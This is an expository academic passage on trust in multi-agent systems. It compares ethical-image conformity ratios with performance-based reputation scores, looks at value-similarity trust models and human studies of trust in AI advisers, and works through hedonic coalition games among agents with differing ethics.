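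The calculation also assumes that every trade is new evidence, which isn't true in an order book. The agent that offered 13 shares made one decision, but the judge may see two trades, one for eight shares and a later one for five. An agent may also buy the same share repeatedly while its price is rising, and the judge learns little from the tenth purchase that it didn't learn from the first. So the judge probably needs to see more than 81 trades. No number of trades will help with Elm, because its ratio stays at 1.

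### Comparisons missing from the results

The agents had few opportunities to act on their trust. An order book matches orders by price, so an agent that places an order does not choose who will fill it. The agents could see who placed each waiting order, so one could hold back when the best offer came from an agent it distrusted, but Boissier and colleagues do not report that any did. They report the ratios but do not measure whether agents that trusted selectively made fewer wrong trades, avoided bad partners or earned more.

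The simulations also don't compare the ethical image with a performance-based reputation. A test of whether the image helps would run the same market with agents that accept any partner, agents that use a performance score such as the beta formula, and agents that use the ethical image. It would then measure each group's profits and the conduct of the partners it chose. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that agents using the simpler score might have chosen the same partners.

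The financial cost of ethics is unknown too. In 2016 Cointe and colleagues wrote that they could not yet say what ethical behaviour costs a trader with a realistic strategy, or how a given population of ethical traders would affect the market. In their 2017 article they say that good investment performance was not the aim. But their experiments included a suitable control group, because the traders without ethics used the same trend rule. With ten traders of each type and ten runs, comparing the average change in portfolio value between traders with and without ethics would have given a first estimate of the cost.

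The 2016 paper describes a control that would be even better, a "hedonic" agent that goes through the whole judgment process but has no moral rules and only one principle, to follow its desires. Any difference in profit between this agent and an ethical one would come from their ethics, not from the time they take to deliberate.

Ethics might not cost these traders any money. A trader that refuses to trade EDF misses the profit when the price rises and cannot sell when it falls. But the trend rule is crude, and if it loses money on average, a moral rule that forbids some of the trades could save money. A result from this market would therefore be weak evidence of what ethics costs a professional fund.

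Cointe's doctoral thesis, *Jugement éthique pour la décision et la coopération dans les systèmes multi-agents* (2017), also reports experiments with ethical asset management. According to the abstract, they test how judgment influences the agents' behaviour and the quality of the image a judge forms of other agents in various situations. Tests of image quality could show how often a judge misclassifies an agent, which the shorter accounts do not settle. The abstract mentions no comparison with performance-based reputation and no measure of profit or of the gain from choosing partners.

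Other researchers could run the missing comparisons. ETHICAA's *Software* page lists a 2018 version of the market simulator, in which agents trade according to ethical considerations and evaluate each other. It needs only a Java development kit and JaCaMo, the platform on which Cointe and colleagues built their agents. A useful first experiment would let the agents refuse orders from others they distrust.

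## Whether an ethical image is more than a reputation score

Nobody would need to compare the ethical image with a performance score if the two were the same thing. A sceptic can argue that they are, using nothing but their definitions:

1. A performance-based reputation is the share of an agent's observed acts that meet a criterion, such as satisfying the customer.
2. An ethical image rests on the conformity ratio, which is the share of observed acts that meet another criterion, being right by the judge's moral theory.
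3. Moral assessment is therefore ordinary reputation with a different criterion.

Both premises are nearly true. The beta formula adds small constants to its counts, but their effect fades as the record grows, and both methods allow weights. Boissier and colleagues sort the images in earlier research into statistical ones, which summarise feedback in a number, and logical ones, which are mental states an agent can reason from. They put the beta score in the statistical group. Their own image belongs to both groups because it is a ratio turned into a belief, but a program could turn a beta score into a belief just as easily.

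So the arithmetic is the same, but the sceptic usually goes further and concludes that a client with a well-designed performance score does not need moral assessment. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, respond to a similar argument about trust in general. They agree with Williamson that the notion of trust would be redundant if trust were only an estimated probability, but they argue that it is more than that. Their reasons are also relevant to the ethical image.

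### A client with two brokers

Suppose a client can give her orders to broker A or broker B, and each order leads to one trade. Broker A fulfils 95% of its orders, but only 30% of its trades conform to the client's ethics. Broker B manages 80% on both counts. The client gains 10 units from each fulfilled order and counts each non-conforming trade as a cost of h units. On average, an order is worth

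- with A: 0.95 × 10 − 0.70h = 9.5 − 0.7h
- with B: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20h = 8 − 0.2h

She does better with B when h is more than 3, because 8 − 0.2h is then more than 9.5 − 0.7h. For example, A scores 8.8 to B's 7.8 when h is 1, but 6 to B's 7 when h is 5.

The sceptic offers her a performance score that includes h. After each order, she records 10 if the broker fulfilled it and 0 if not, then subtracts h if the trade did not conform. Over many orders, the average approaches 9.5 − 0.7h for A and 8 − 0.2h for B. If she chooses the broker with the higher average, she makes the same choice as before at every value of h, without forming a separate ethical image.

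This only works if the score is graded. The simpler suggestion of marking every objectionable trade "unsatisfactory" and applying the beta formula gives a mild moral objection the same weight as a complete failure to deliver. An order then counts as satisfactory only if the broker fulfilled it with a conforming trade, which is true of at most 30% of A's orders and at least 60% of B's. B therefore scores higher even for a client whose h is 1 and who ought to hire A.

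Even the graded score depends on moral judgement. Before the client can subtract h, she has to decide which trades failed to conform, using the same rules and principles she would have used to form the image. The sceptic has shown that she can combine her moral verdicts with her other ratings in one score. To show that moral assessment is more than another rating, a defender has to find a role for the verdicts that subtracting h cannot fill.

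### Harm to people who never hired the broker

An ethical image could add to a reputation score by including harm to third parties. Suppose each non-conforming trade harms the villagers near a mine by 4 units and doesn't affect the client. A is better by 9.5 to 8 if the client counts only her own gains, but B is better by 7.2 to 6.7 once she includes the villagers' losses. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, advises looking first at the enterprise that well-deserved trust serves, since partners can be reliable towards each other while exploiting others.

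The sceptic has a good answer, because the calculation doesn't require h to be a loss to the client herself. If she cares about the villagers as much as about herself, she can set h at 4, and B will have the better score. If she doesn't care about them, a negative ethical image of A is unlikely to change her mind.

This defeats third-party harm as an objection to the reduction, but in practice somebody still has to look at the trades, because satisfied customers don't report damage to strangers. The conformity ratio isn't obviously the best way to record what they find. Cedar marked Birch down for buying a falling share, which harmed nobody. With equal weights, a trade that ruined a whole valley would count no more than that purchase. A client worried about the villagers would learn more from an estimate of the damage per trade.

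### What the broker will do next

A defender of the ethical image could say that principles predict conduct in situations nobody has observed yet. A performance score covers the kinds of task a broker has already done, but someone who knows what the broker will and won't do on principle can also predict some of its conduct in new kinds of task.

Castelfranchi and Falcone make a similar point with a case from the debate about Williamson. An anxious father fears that the young man accompanying his daughter might assault her. He asks his son, who is at the same school, about the man's education, character and morality, not for the probability of an assault. A theory that contains only the probability cannot explain how the father knows that the man's artistic talent and the colour of his car don't matter.

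They add that two partners with the same overall probability of success can call for different treatment. Their model calculates the degree of trust by multiplying one's confidence that the other agent will have the opportunity to act, one's confidence that it is able to, and one's confidence that it will. Suppose two brokers have equal opportunities. One scores 0.9 on ability and 0.6 on willingness, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.9. Ability times willingness is 0.54 for both, but the first broker needs a better incentive and the second needs training. A client may also accept a risk that comes from difficult circumstances but refuse an equal risk that comes from the partner.

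All this supports keeping a detailed picture of a partner. It does little to support the conformity ratio, which is as opaque as the single probability that Castelfranchi and Falcone criticise and ignores the broker's own principles. Two brokers could have the same ratio of 0.8 for different reasons. One sees nothing wrong with nuclear power but otherwise agrees with the judge, and a fifth of its trades were in nuclear companies. The other occasionally breaks each of the judge's rules, with no pattern. For a client who wants no energy shares at all, the first broker should conform every time and the second only about 80% of the time.

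The judge can tell the two brokers apart by keeping a separate moral image for each set of rules. Customers can do the same with performance, by rating a broker separately on bonds and on shares, but separate scores don't help with something completely new. Suppose a company starts burning waste gas to power its computers, and neither broker has ever traded anything like it. A table of past scores has no entry for this case. If the judge has worked out that one of the brokers objects to all fossil fuels, it can still make a prediction, because it has an explanation of the broker's record as well as an average.

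So principles can add something to a score if the judge tries to work out which principles the other agent has. A blind judgment skips this step. Inferring principles is also difficult because several rules may fit the same record, as Little John would find if it tried to infer Friar Tuck's rule about stealing. The benefit isn't special to morality, since a client who discovers that her broker can't read a balance sheet can also predict failures she hasn't seen yet.

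### Refusing to take part

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. Suppose a client is considering broker A, which will go on buying coal mines for its other customers whether or not she hires it. Her own order is harmless, A would handle it better than broker B, and nobody loses anything if she hires A. She may still refuse, because she doesn't want to pay commission to a business she considers wrong, or to be one of its customers.

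A fixed h cannot reproduce this refusal. If a fulfilled order gains the client g units, she does better with B only when h is more than 0.3g. Raising the gain from 10 to 100 raises this threshold from 3 to 30, so a client with an h of 5 would leave B and hire A. A client who refuses to be complicit stays with B, because a larger gain doesn't weaken her reason for refusing. She uses her moral verdicts to decide which brokers are eligible, and compares performance only among those.

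The sceptic can copy her behaviour by adding a filter, for example one that excludes every broker whose conformity ratio is under 0.6. Similarly, in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model of trust, an agent may refuse to rely on a partner because a possible loss is intolerable, however unlikely the loss and however large the reward. But a sceptic who adds a moral filter has given up the claim that moral assessment is just one more item in the client's payoff, because the filter overrides the payoff.

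A more serious worry is that her refusal helps nobody. The villagers are no better off, A finds another customer, and the client gets worse service. Whether she has a reason to refuse depends on what makes a person complicit. If complicity requires making a difference to the wrong, she isn't complicit here, and the only remaining issue is harm to third parties, which h can handle. If taking part is enough, she may have a reason to refuse even though her own custom changes nothing, since A's customers together keep it in business. A consequentialist client will probably prefer the first view and a duty-based client the second. Complicity therefore defeats the reduction only for clients whose moral theory gives weight to taking part, and a client can't determine which theory to hold from data about A's trades.

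Simpson's *The Value of Trust* (2023) offers some indirect support for the second view. He accepts that threats, deceit and manipulation sometimes secure another person's help more efficiently than trust does, but he thinks something is still lost, because they treat the person as a tool. An egoist could appreciate every practical benefit of trust and miss this. The support is indirect because Simpson's point is about respect for the partner, whereas complicity is about the people the partner harms. In both cases, though, results are not the only reason for dealing with someone one way rather than another.

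Anyone who refuses partners on these grounds also needs to know where to stop. A's bank, landlord and accountant all take some part in its business, and so do the people who deal with them. A client who refused them all would soon have nobody left to trade with. The conformity ratio doesn't help her decide where to stop, because it doesn't show whether her own fees would pay for the wrong trades or whether A made them for customers like her. A broker with a ratio of 0.99 could still be one she should avoid if its one wrong trade in a hundred was terrible enough.

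### Verdicts that a broker can dispute

The last reply concerns the reasons behind a verdict. A broker given only a score of 0.3 has no stated reason to dispute. If the judge says that the broker bought shares in a company that runs nuclear plants, the broker can answer that the company sold its plants last year. Boissier and colleagues consider it very important that agents can justify their decisions to the agents that judge them. They criticise standard methods of planning by expected reward because an agent using them can explain a decision only by pointing out that it maximised the reward.

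Customers' complaints, however, can also be disputed. A broker accused of filling an order late can answer that the exchange was closed that day. To distinguish moral verdicts from such complaints, a defender has to say that the broker can challenge the standard behind a moral verdict as well as the facts. It would be odd for a broker to argue that a client shouldn't want her orders filled, but not odd to argue that she is wrong about nuclear power.

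The model of Boissier and colleagues doesn't go this far. It treats every ethical judgment as relative to the beliefs, rules and principles the judge used. If Cedar's verdict means only that a trade was wrong by Cedar's principles, Birch can dispute the facts or show that Cedar misapplied those principles, but Birch can't refute the verdict by showing that the principles are bad. Arguing about principles is pointless unless the judge can change its mind about them. Boissier and colleagues discuss how an agent's ethics might change over its lifetime, but in their procedure for building trust the judge's principles stay fixed.

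The procedure also loses the judge's reasons, because it records whether a trade conformed but not which principle the trade failed or which beliefs led to that result. This would be easy to fix, since the program works with explicit rules. Bonnet's lecture slides, *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents* (2023), list interpretable decisions among the merits of such designs. If Cedar stored the failed principle and the relevant beliefs with each verdict, Birch could look for the mistake. Without them, a broker has no more to dispute in the conformity ratio than in the beta score.

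It is also unclear who would dispute a judgment when the broker is a program. Bonnet warns that programming an agent to be ethical produces only a simulation of ethics, whose decisions a human observer can judge. Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, observe that philosophical theories of trust generally require the trusted party to be a moral agent. If a trading program isn't one, its operator will have to answer for it. But an operator can still correct a false belief about a nuclear company, so the reply holds in a weaker form. It gives judges a reason to record the grounds for their judgments, though doing so would also improve a performance score.

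### Trust without a good record

Both the sceptic and the defender of the ethical image have so far assumed that a client should trust a broker because of its record. Horsburgh (1960), in *The Ethics of Trust*, described a kind of trust that doesn't fit this assumption. In what he called therapeutic trust, one person trusts another in the hope of making them more trustworthy. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, discusses an example in which the trusted person, a nephew, has no track record. Simpson takes from Horsburgh the phrase "dilemmas of trust" for cases where a person's evidence conflicts with some other consideration, as when a friend denies an accusation that the evidence supports.

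Suppose a new broker makes conforming trades 50% of the time when its clients check everything it does, but 80% of the time when they trust it to act freely. A record collected under close checking will settle at 0.5, so a client who requires 0.6 will never trust the broker or discover that it would have deserved her trust. The sceptic can correctly reply that she should use the probability of good conduct given that she trusts the broker, which is 0.8. But she has no record from which to estimate that probability until somebody takes the risk of trusting it.

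Simpson mainly argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust only the trustworthy. A policy of trusting everybody in order to improve them would benefit cheats. Therapeutic trust makes most sense when the client can bear to lose what she entrusts and has some reason to think the other party will respond.

None of this favours the ethical image over a performance score, because the number of fulfilled orders could mislead the client in the same way. In the asset market model, the tolerance and forgiveness settings only change how the judge reads the record. The judge cannot use trust to improve an agent's conduct, and trust would not change the trading programs in that market anyway, since a program with fixed rules and principles will make the same trades whether or not anyone trusts it.

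## Trust computed from shared values

A client with no record of a broker's trades could ask what the broker values. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues build a model of trust on this idea in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019). They argue that past observations help little in an unfamiliar situation, but knowing what the other agent values may still help. In their example, a client who values beauty can trust an architect who also values it to deliver a beautiful design.

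The paper defines agent A's trust in agent B, for a given action, as a weighted sum of two parts. The first is based on B's reliability in past dealings and is 0 if there were none. The second, which most of the paper is about, is based on what A knows about B, and the only knowledge it uses is B's values.

### Counting shared and opposed values

Each agent has a list of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten broad ones, such as benevolence, power and security. Chhogyal and colleagues expect every agent to hold all ten, so they use narrower values that can differ between agents. For each action, an agent selects the values it cares about. Someone buying furniture, for example, may care about functionality but not beauty. Some pairs of values are opposed, and an agent cannot pursue both in the same action.

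Let V_A and V_B be the values that A and B select for an action. A's trust in B is

|V_A ∩ V_B| − |V_A ⊥ V_B|.

The first term is the number of values A and B share. The second is the number of A's values that at least one of B's values opposes. In the paper's example, A values a, b, c and d, while B values a, b, e, f and g, and both e and f oppose c. A and B share two values, a and b, and B's values oppose one of A's, c, so A's trust in B is 2 − 1 = 1.

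By the same formula, B's trust in A is 2 − 2 = 0, because two of B's values, e and f, conflict with c, which A values. B trusts A less than A trusts B only because B's opposition to c takes up two entries on its list. The score therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the values. In the asset market, "environment" has three narrower values under it, so two agents that list all three would share three values, while two that list only "environment" would share one.

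The formula also weights every value equally. Chhogyal and colleagues give the example of two hotels, one near the sights and one that is cheaper but further out. Two travellers who care about both price and convenience will choose differently if they rank those values differently. Chhogyal and colleagues suggest comparing rankings instead, for example by counting the pairs of values that two agents put in opposite orders.

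### Partners who choose further partners

Chhogyal and colleagues extend the formula to delegation. A customer asks a carpenter for a red chair, and the carpenter has to hire a painter. A cautious carpenter gives the painter credit only for values that all three of them share. A bold carpenter gives credit for any value that the painter shares with either the customer or the carpenter. Both subtract credit for each value held by the customer or the carpenter that the painter opposes.

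Suppose the customer and the carpenter have the lists of A and B above, and the painter values a, e and h. Because h opposes g, the painter opposes two values, c and g. The cautious carpenter's trust is 1 − 2 = −1, and the bold carpenter's is 2 − 2 = 0. A carpenter who ignored the customer would calculate 2 − 1 = 1. The bold carpenter gives the painter credit for e even though e conflicts with something the customer values.

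Adding up the trust at each step gives a total for the whole chain. Chhogyal and colleagues state a theorem that bold agents always reach a total at least as high as cautious ones. The theorem holds if both chains contain the same agents, but it can fail if the bold agents choose different partners. In another of their examples, the customer values a, b, c and e, and the carpenter values a and b. A cautious carpenter hires a painter who values b, with a trust of 1. A bold one hires a painter who values c and e, with a trust of 2. If we add a varnish supplier, the only one available, who values b and x, where x opposes both c and e, the cautious painter's trust in the supplier is 1, but the bold painter's is 1 − 2 = −1. The two steps total 2 for the cautious chain and 1 for the bold one.

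The paper leaves open how trust should change over time. The customer might replace her original trust in the carpenter with the total for the chain. Chhogyal and colleagues find this plausible if the total is lower, because she may have overestimated the carpenter before she knew who else was involved. If the total is higher, they find it hard to explain why her trust should rise. They support the model with proofs and small examples and do not simulate it, so they offer no evidence that agents who choose partners this way end up with better ones.

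### Two brokers judged by values and by trades

Suppose Cedar wants a broker to buy shares for it. For this action, Cedar values renewable energy, climate protection, environmental reporting and patience. One broker, Birch, declares climate protection, environmental reporting and quick profit, which opposes patience. Another broker, Alder, declares the same four values as Cedar but buys any share that is rising. Cedar also watches ten trades by each broker and calculates each one's conformity ratio.

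| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Values shared with Cedar | 4 | 2 |
| Cedar's values that the broker opposes | 0 | 1 |
| Trust from values | 4 | 1 |
| Conforming trades out of ten | 3 | 7 |
| Conformity ratio | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Cedar would choose Alder if it compared the brokers' declared values, but Birch if it compared their observed trades. Alder has the highest score the formula allows, and any broker that knows Cedar's list of values can get the same score by copying the list. A dishonest broker that doesn't know the list can declare as many popular values as possible, since an extra value lowers the score only if it opposes one of Cedar's.

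Chhogyal and colleagues assume that A can see B's values, and they call this a strong assumption. In the conference version of *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019), they also assume that agents are cooperative. They suggest that A could use its beliefs about B's values instead of seeing them directly. But if Cedar bases those beliefs on what Alder says, Alder can still lie, and if it bases them on what Alder does, it again needs a record of conduct.

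Alder could also be sincere and still ignore its values whenever a price is rising. The model excludes this by assuming that an agent's action advances all of the agent's values relevant to that action. Chhogyal and colleagues sketch a version without this assumption, in which trust rises with each shared value the action advances and falls with each one it sets back. This version would expose Alder's coal purchases, but only if Cedar knows how they affect each value, and using it would be close to judging acts.

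Judging acts has the opposite weakness, because an agent can act well for reasons unrelated to the judge's values. Elm, the random trader that could only trade Legrand, had a perfect moral ratio, but its value-based score is 0 because it has no values. A broker that avoids coal only because a regulator is watching will have a good ratio until the regulator leaves. Cedar could see this risk in an honest list of the broker's values. The score alone would be less useful, because a broker that shares two of Cedar's values and opposes two others also gets 0.

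Agents can honestly report matching values and still disagree about principles. When Cedar ranked duty above desire, its ratio for Birch fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Cedar's values stayed the same, so the value-based score would not have changed.

Cedar could combine both kinds of evidence by treating each declaration as a few imaginary trades. Suppose it counts Alder's list as four good trades and one bad one, and Birch's as three good and two bad. If these replace the one good and one bad trade that the beta formula adds for a stranger, Alder starts at 4/5, or 0.8, and Birch at 3/5, or 0.6. After the ten real trades, Alder has 7/15, or 0.47, and Birch has 10/15, or 0.67. The declarations matter less as real trades accumulate. In Chhogyal and colleagues' weighted sum, a declaration would count as much after a thousand trades as before the first, unless somebody changed the weights.

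### Do people trust agents that share their values?

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, studied 89 people aged 22 to 32, recruited through university mailing lists. They used a questionnaire to rank Schwartz's ten values by their importance to each participant. The participant then imagined rescuing a hostage from a building with advice from five artificial agents, presented in random order. One agent promoted the participant's top two values, another the next two, and so on. Every agent reported the same traces of gunpowder and recommended the same protective gear, so they differed only in the values they expressed. After each agent's advice, the participant rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

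Participants trusted agents more when they considered them more similar. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.46, so in about 73% of pairs of ratings, ignoring ties, the agent with the higher similarity rating also had the higher trust rating. Similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust. When choosing an agent to take into the building, more than 72% of participants picked the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% gave common values as the reason.

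However, the researchers failed to control similarity. Participants rated the agent with their third and fourth values as more similar to them than the agent with their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that some of the top values, such as self-direction, seemed irrelevant to a hostage rescue. They dropped the five categories and analysed the ratings alone. They found a correlation between two ratings that the same person gave the same agent in quick succession. Anyone who liked an agent's advice may have rated it higher on both.

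Li and Xu (2025) controlled similarity more successfully in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*. They showed 116 people charts that compared their own values with those of two advisers, one similar and one dissimilar. Half the participants saw AI advisers and half saw human ones. The participants then imagined decisions in finance, healthcare and human resources.

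Participants preferred the similar adviser. For AI advisers, the average preference was 0.92 standard deviations above zero when Li and Xu asked whose advice people would seek, and 1.63 when they asked whose advice people would adopt. The figures for human advisers were almost the same, 1.00 and 1.60. These effects are large, but participants had little other information when choosing between the advisers. The experiment supports the same hypothesis as Mehrotra and colleagues' study, but it isn't a direct replication because its design is different.

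Other results are less uniform. In two of the three experiments in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021) found no statistical evidence that people trusted a self-driving car more when it shared their duty-based belief. They concluded that the effect depends on which value is shared. Liu and Moore (2025) found that trust in AI decisions also depends on people's general attitude to AI. Programs may respond to shared values much as people do. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), language-model agents tended to rate each other as more trustworthy when they were assigned similar values.

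Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, gave people dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. When a person and the AI disagreed, the person was more likely to switch if the AI's values were similar to their own. Yet the dissimilar AI had more influence on decisions overall, which is possible if it disagreed more often. For example, an AI that disagrees in 10% of cases and persuades people in 40% of those changes 4% of decisions, while an AI that disagrees in 50% of cases and persuades people in 20% of those changes 10%. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the greater willingness to switch to the ethical values the AI displayed through its recommendations, not to any perception that it was similar, so participants were responding to something closer to conduct than to a declaration of values.

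### Likeness or reliability

These studies mostly examine whom people trust, not whom they should trust. Mehrotra and colleagues gave every agent the same facts, and no participant found out whether the advice worked. Li and Xu also used hypothetical decisions, so neither study could show that advisers similar to the participants are more reliable.

One of Li and Xu's results suggests that people respond partly to an adviser's similarity to themselves. Half of the decisions depended on facts and half on values. Across AI and human advisers combined, people preferred the similar adviser about as strongly for both kinds of decision, and the data favoured no difference by roughly six to one. An adviser's views on tradition or ambition are a poor guide to whether it has its facts right. But the preference has some justification, because an adviser who shares a client's aims may have less reason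 to mislead her.

Shared values are at best evidence that a partner is willing, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's model of trust also requires the partner to be able. *Value centric trust in multiagent systems*, which combines similarity with reputation, lists capability as a value, but a broker can value capability without being capable.

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found in a simulation that trust can also be low when values match and the advice is good. A person searches a series of buildings, and a robot recommends whether to use armoured protection at each one. Using protection takes time, and going without it reduces health if there is a threat inside. The person and the robot each put weights on health and time. The person's trust follows a beta distribution, as in Jøsang and Ismail's system, and a recommendation counts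 as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's weights.

Suppose the person and the robot both give health a weight of 0.9 and time a weight of 0.1, and a building has a 20% chance of containing a threat. In the simulation, lost time and lost health each carry a penalty of 10 before weighting. Using protection takes time, so its penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Going without it has a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9 if there is a threat, or 1.8 on average. The robot therefore correctly recommends protection. But four times out of five there is no threat, and the person counts the recommendation as a failure because it wasted time. If successes and failures have equal weight, trust will drift towards 0.2, even though the person and the robot value health and time identically.

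When the weights differed, the simulated person lost trust mainly if threats were common. Bhat and colleagues then ran a high-risk version with real participants. A robot that learned each person's weights during the mission gained more trust than one that did not adapt, provided that neither robot started with a good estimate of those weights.

Similarity should predict conduct best when an agent's declared values determine its actions. The ethical traders in the asset market trade according to their rules, so a judge that could read those rules would learn a lot before the first trade. A human broker's declared values may have no connection to what the broker buys. To find out, researchers could collect brokers' declarations in advance and check whether brokers whose values match a client's later make more trades that the client considers right.

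## Forming groups whose members hold different ideals

Cedar's choice between two brokers affected only Cedar and the broker it hired. When several agents want to run a fund together, each has to accept all the others, and if one leaves, the rest may no longer want to stay. They also need to agree on what the fund may buy. *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) uses the term collective ethics for the moral rules and principles that guide agents when they act together, whether in a brief coalition or a lasting organisation.

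### The Merry Men and the Soldiers

In the example, the Robin Hood program and its companion Little John have the same four moral rules. Friar Tuck, another companion, shares three of them but replaces the fourth, a ban on stealing from the poor, with a ban on all stealing.

Robin Hood and Little John notice that they have similar ethics and that it would be useful to rob the rich together, so they form an organisation called the Merry Men. The Sheriff of Nottingham finds other agents who think all stealing is immoral, and forms the Soldiers to enforce this rule.

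Friar Tuck could plausibly join either group. It shares three rules with the Merry Men, and its fourth is the rule the Soldiers enforce. In the example it joins the Merry Men, and Cointe and colleagues consider several ways to deal with the remaining difference. The group could treat Tuck's rule as an exception or revise its collective ethics to suit Tuck, or Tuck could set its own ethics aside. If neither side gives way, Tuck can limit itself to actions approved under both ethics, which here means giving to the poor.

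This compromise is possible because the Merry Men's rules allow members to rob the rich but do not require it. Tuck can obey every rule of the group without ever stealing. Tuck still differs from the others over the activity they founded the group for. The others may have stolen the money Tuck gives away, and a rule against stealing does not settle whether Tuck may hand it out. Counting shared rules would therefore overestimate how well Tuck fits in.

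Joining is harder when nobody has written the group's ethics down. An organisation with an explicit ethics can make admission depend on it, for example by letting only agents that follow the code of medical ethics see patient records. An implicit ethics exists only because the members' own ethics are similar. A candidate has to infer it from what the members do, which is hard because two groups with different ethics may behave differently only in rare situations.

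Membership can also change how others judge an agent. When the Sheriff learns that Tuck has joined the Merry Men, it may judge Tuck more harshly, even if it has never seen Tuck steal. This is reasonable if members usually take part in what their group is known for, but it would misjudge Tuck. To avoid this mistake, the Sheriff would need to know whether the Merry Men let members opt out of robberies.

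Members who no longer accept the collective ethics can leave and found a new organisation that keeps the old ethics except for the part they object to. Cointe and colleagues think the main difficulty is identifying that part. They also expect that a group might split if its ethics became inconsistent, and that two groups with similar ethics might merge. Their position paper contains no procedure for deciding when two ethics are similar enough for agents to found, join or leave a group.

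### Ranking the possible groups

Economists and computer scientists use hedonic games to study which groups agents form. In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own group, and ranks all the groups that include it, with ties allowed. A solution divides the agents into groups so that each agent belongs to exactly one.

Whether a division lasts depends both on how agents rank the possible groups and on when they are prepared to leave one. Researchers usually assume that all the agents in a game apply the same standard for leaving, but Vallée and Bonnet (2018), in *Jeux de coalitions hédoniques à concepts de solution multiples*, let each agent have its own. In their example of a car-sharing service, one traveller gets into the car they like best even if the passengers object, another joins only if the passengers agree, and a third changes cars only if this is better for everyone.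 The travellers could differ in this way even if they all ranked the possible groups of passengers identically.

In one of their worked examples, three agents, whom we can call Hazel, Ivy and Juniper, have the following rankings.

| | Hazel | Ivy | Juniper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | With Ivy | With Juniper | With Ivy |
| Second choice | Alone | All three together | All three together |
| Third choice | All three together | With Hazel | Alone |
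| Last choice | With Juniper | Alone | With Hazel |

Three agents can divide into groups in five ways. Hazel accepts a division if it could not gain by moving to another group or being alone. Ivy accepts any division that leaves it no worse off than being alone. Juniper accepts a division unless another would make Juniper better off without making anyone else worse off.

| Division | Hazel | Ivy | Juniper |
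|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Hazel alone, Ivy with Juniper | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ivy alone, Hazel with Juniper | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Juniper alone, Hazel with Ivy | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Everyone alone | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Ivy accepts any group because being alone is its last choice. Hazel's first choice is to pair with Ivy, and its second is to be alone, which it prefers to being with Juniper or with both of the others. If everyone is alone, Hazel would therefore rather join Ivy, but if Ivy is already with Juniper, Hazel would rather stay alone.

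Juniper rejects putting all three in one group because everyone would gain if Hazel left. It rejects being paired with Hazel because both would rather be alone and Ivy would be unaffected. If everyone is alone, Juniper and Ivy could both gain by pairing up, without affecting Hazel.

Two divisions satisfy all three agents' standards. In the first, Hazel is alone, Ivy and Juniper get their first choice, and Hazel gets its second. In the second, Juniper is alone, Hazel gets its first choice, and the other two get only their third. Juniper accepts the second division because any change that helped it would hurt Hazel. Ivy accepts it, even though Ivy and Juniper would both rather be together, because Ivy's standard requires only that it be no worse off than alone. If Ivy adopted Hazel's standard, it would leave Hazel for Juniper, and only the first division would satisfy everyone. An agent with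 an undemanding standard can therefore miss a better group that was open to it.

### Why some games have no solution

With other rankings and standards, there may be no division that everyone accepts. Vallée and Bonnet show this with two agents, one that prefers to be alone and one that prefers company. Under the standards in their example, the first agent accepts only being apart, and the second accepts only being together.

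Moral judgement can easily produce a pair in which only one agent wants to form a group. Suppose Friar Tuck and Little John rank groups by whether they approve of the members' conduct. Little John approves of Tuck, because an agent that never steals never steals from the poor. Tuck disapproves of Little John, who robs the rich. Little John therefore wants to form a group and Tuck does not. They could still settle on staying apart if, by Little John's standard, an agent should join only where it is welcome.

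Boissier and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often agents with different standards can be satisfied together. For each number of agents from three to seven, they generated 1,000 games with random rankings and standards and counted the divisions that every agent accepted.

| Agents | Possible divisions | Average number acceptable to all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.199 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.547 |
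| 5 | 52 | 2.193 |
| 6 | 203 | 3.14 |
| 7 | 877 | 6.053 |

Larger groups find agreement less easily, even though the average number of acceptable divisions rises. About 80% of the games with three agents had at least one acceptable division, compared with only about 40% of the games with seven. The average could still be six because the acceptable divisions were unevenly spread across games. For example, if four games have 15 acceptable divisions each and six games have none, the average is six, but most of the games have no solution. The average rises because the number of possible divisions grows so quickly. The share of divisions that were acceptable fell from 24% with three agents to 0.7% with seven.

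Random rankings are a poor model of agents that choose companions for moral reasons. Two agents with identical rules have the same reason to want each other, which should make agreement easier than in a random game. But strict agents like Tuck reject others who would accept them, which should make agreement harder. The simulations do not show which effect is larger.

Agents can also find a solution by lowering their standards. In a second version of the game, each agent ranks several standards and falls back on a less preferred one if necessary. Boissier and colleagues select the division that minimises how far any agent has to fall back, then compare the agent that falls back next furthest, and so on. In their continuation of the three-agent example, every agent most prefers to insist on its favourite group. The rule selects the division with Hazel alone, which requires only Hazel to fall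 back, to its second standard. With Juniper alone, Ivy would have to fall back to its fifth.

In 10,000 random games of this kind with five agents, about 60% needed no concession, and another 31% needed only one agent to give up its first standard for its second. The method rewards stubbornness, because an agent that lists only one standard has no other to fall back on. The other agents then have to make all the concessions, and if they cannot, there is no solution.

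### How hard it is to find a division

For seven of the eight standards in the report, an agent can quickly check whether it accepts a given division. Under the eighth, Juniper can quickly verify a better alternative if somebody points one out, but before accepting a division it has to check that no alternative is better. No known method always does this quickly.

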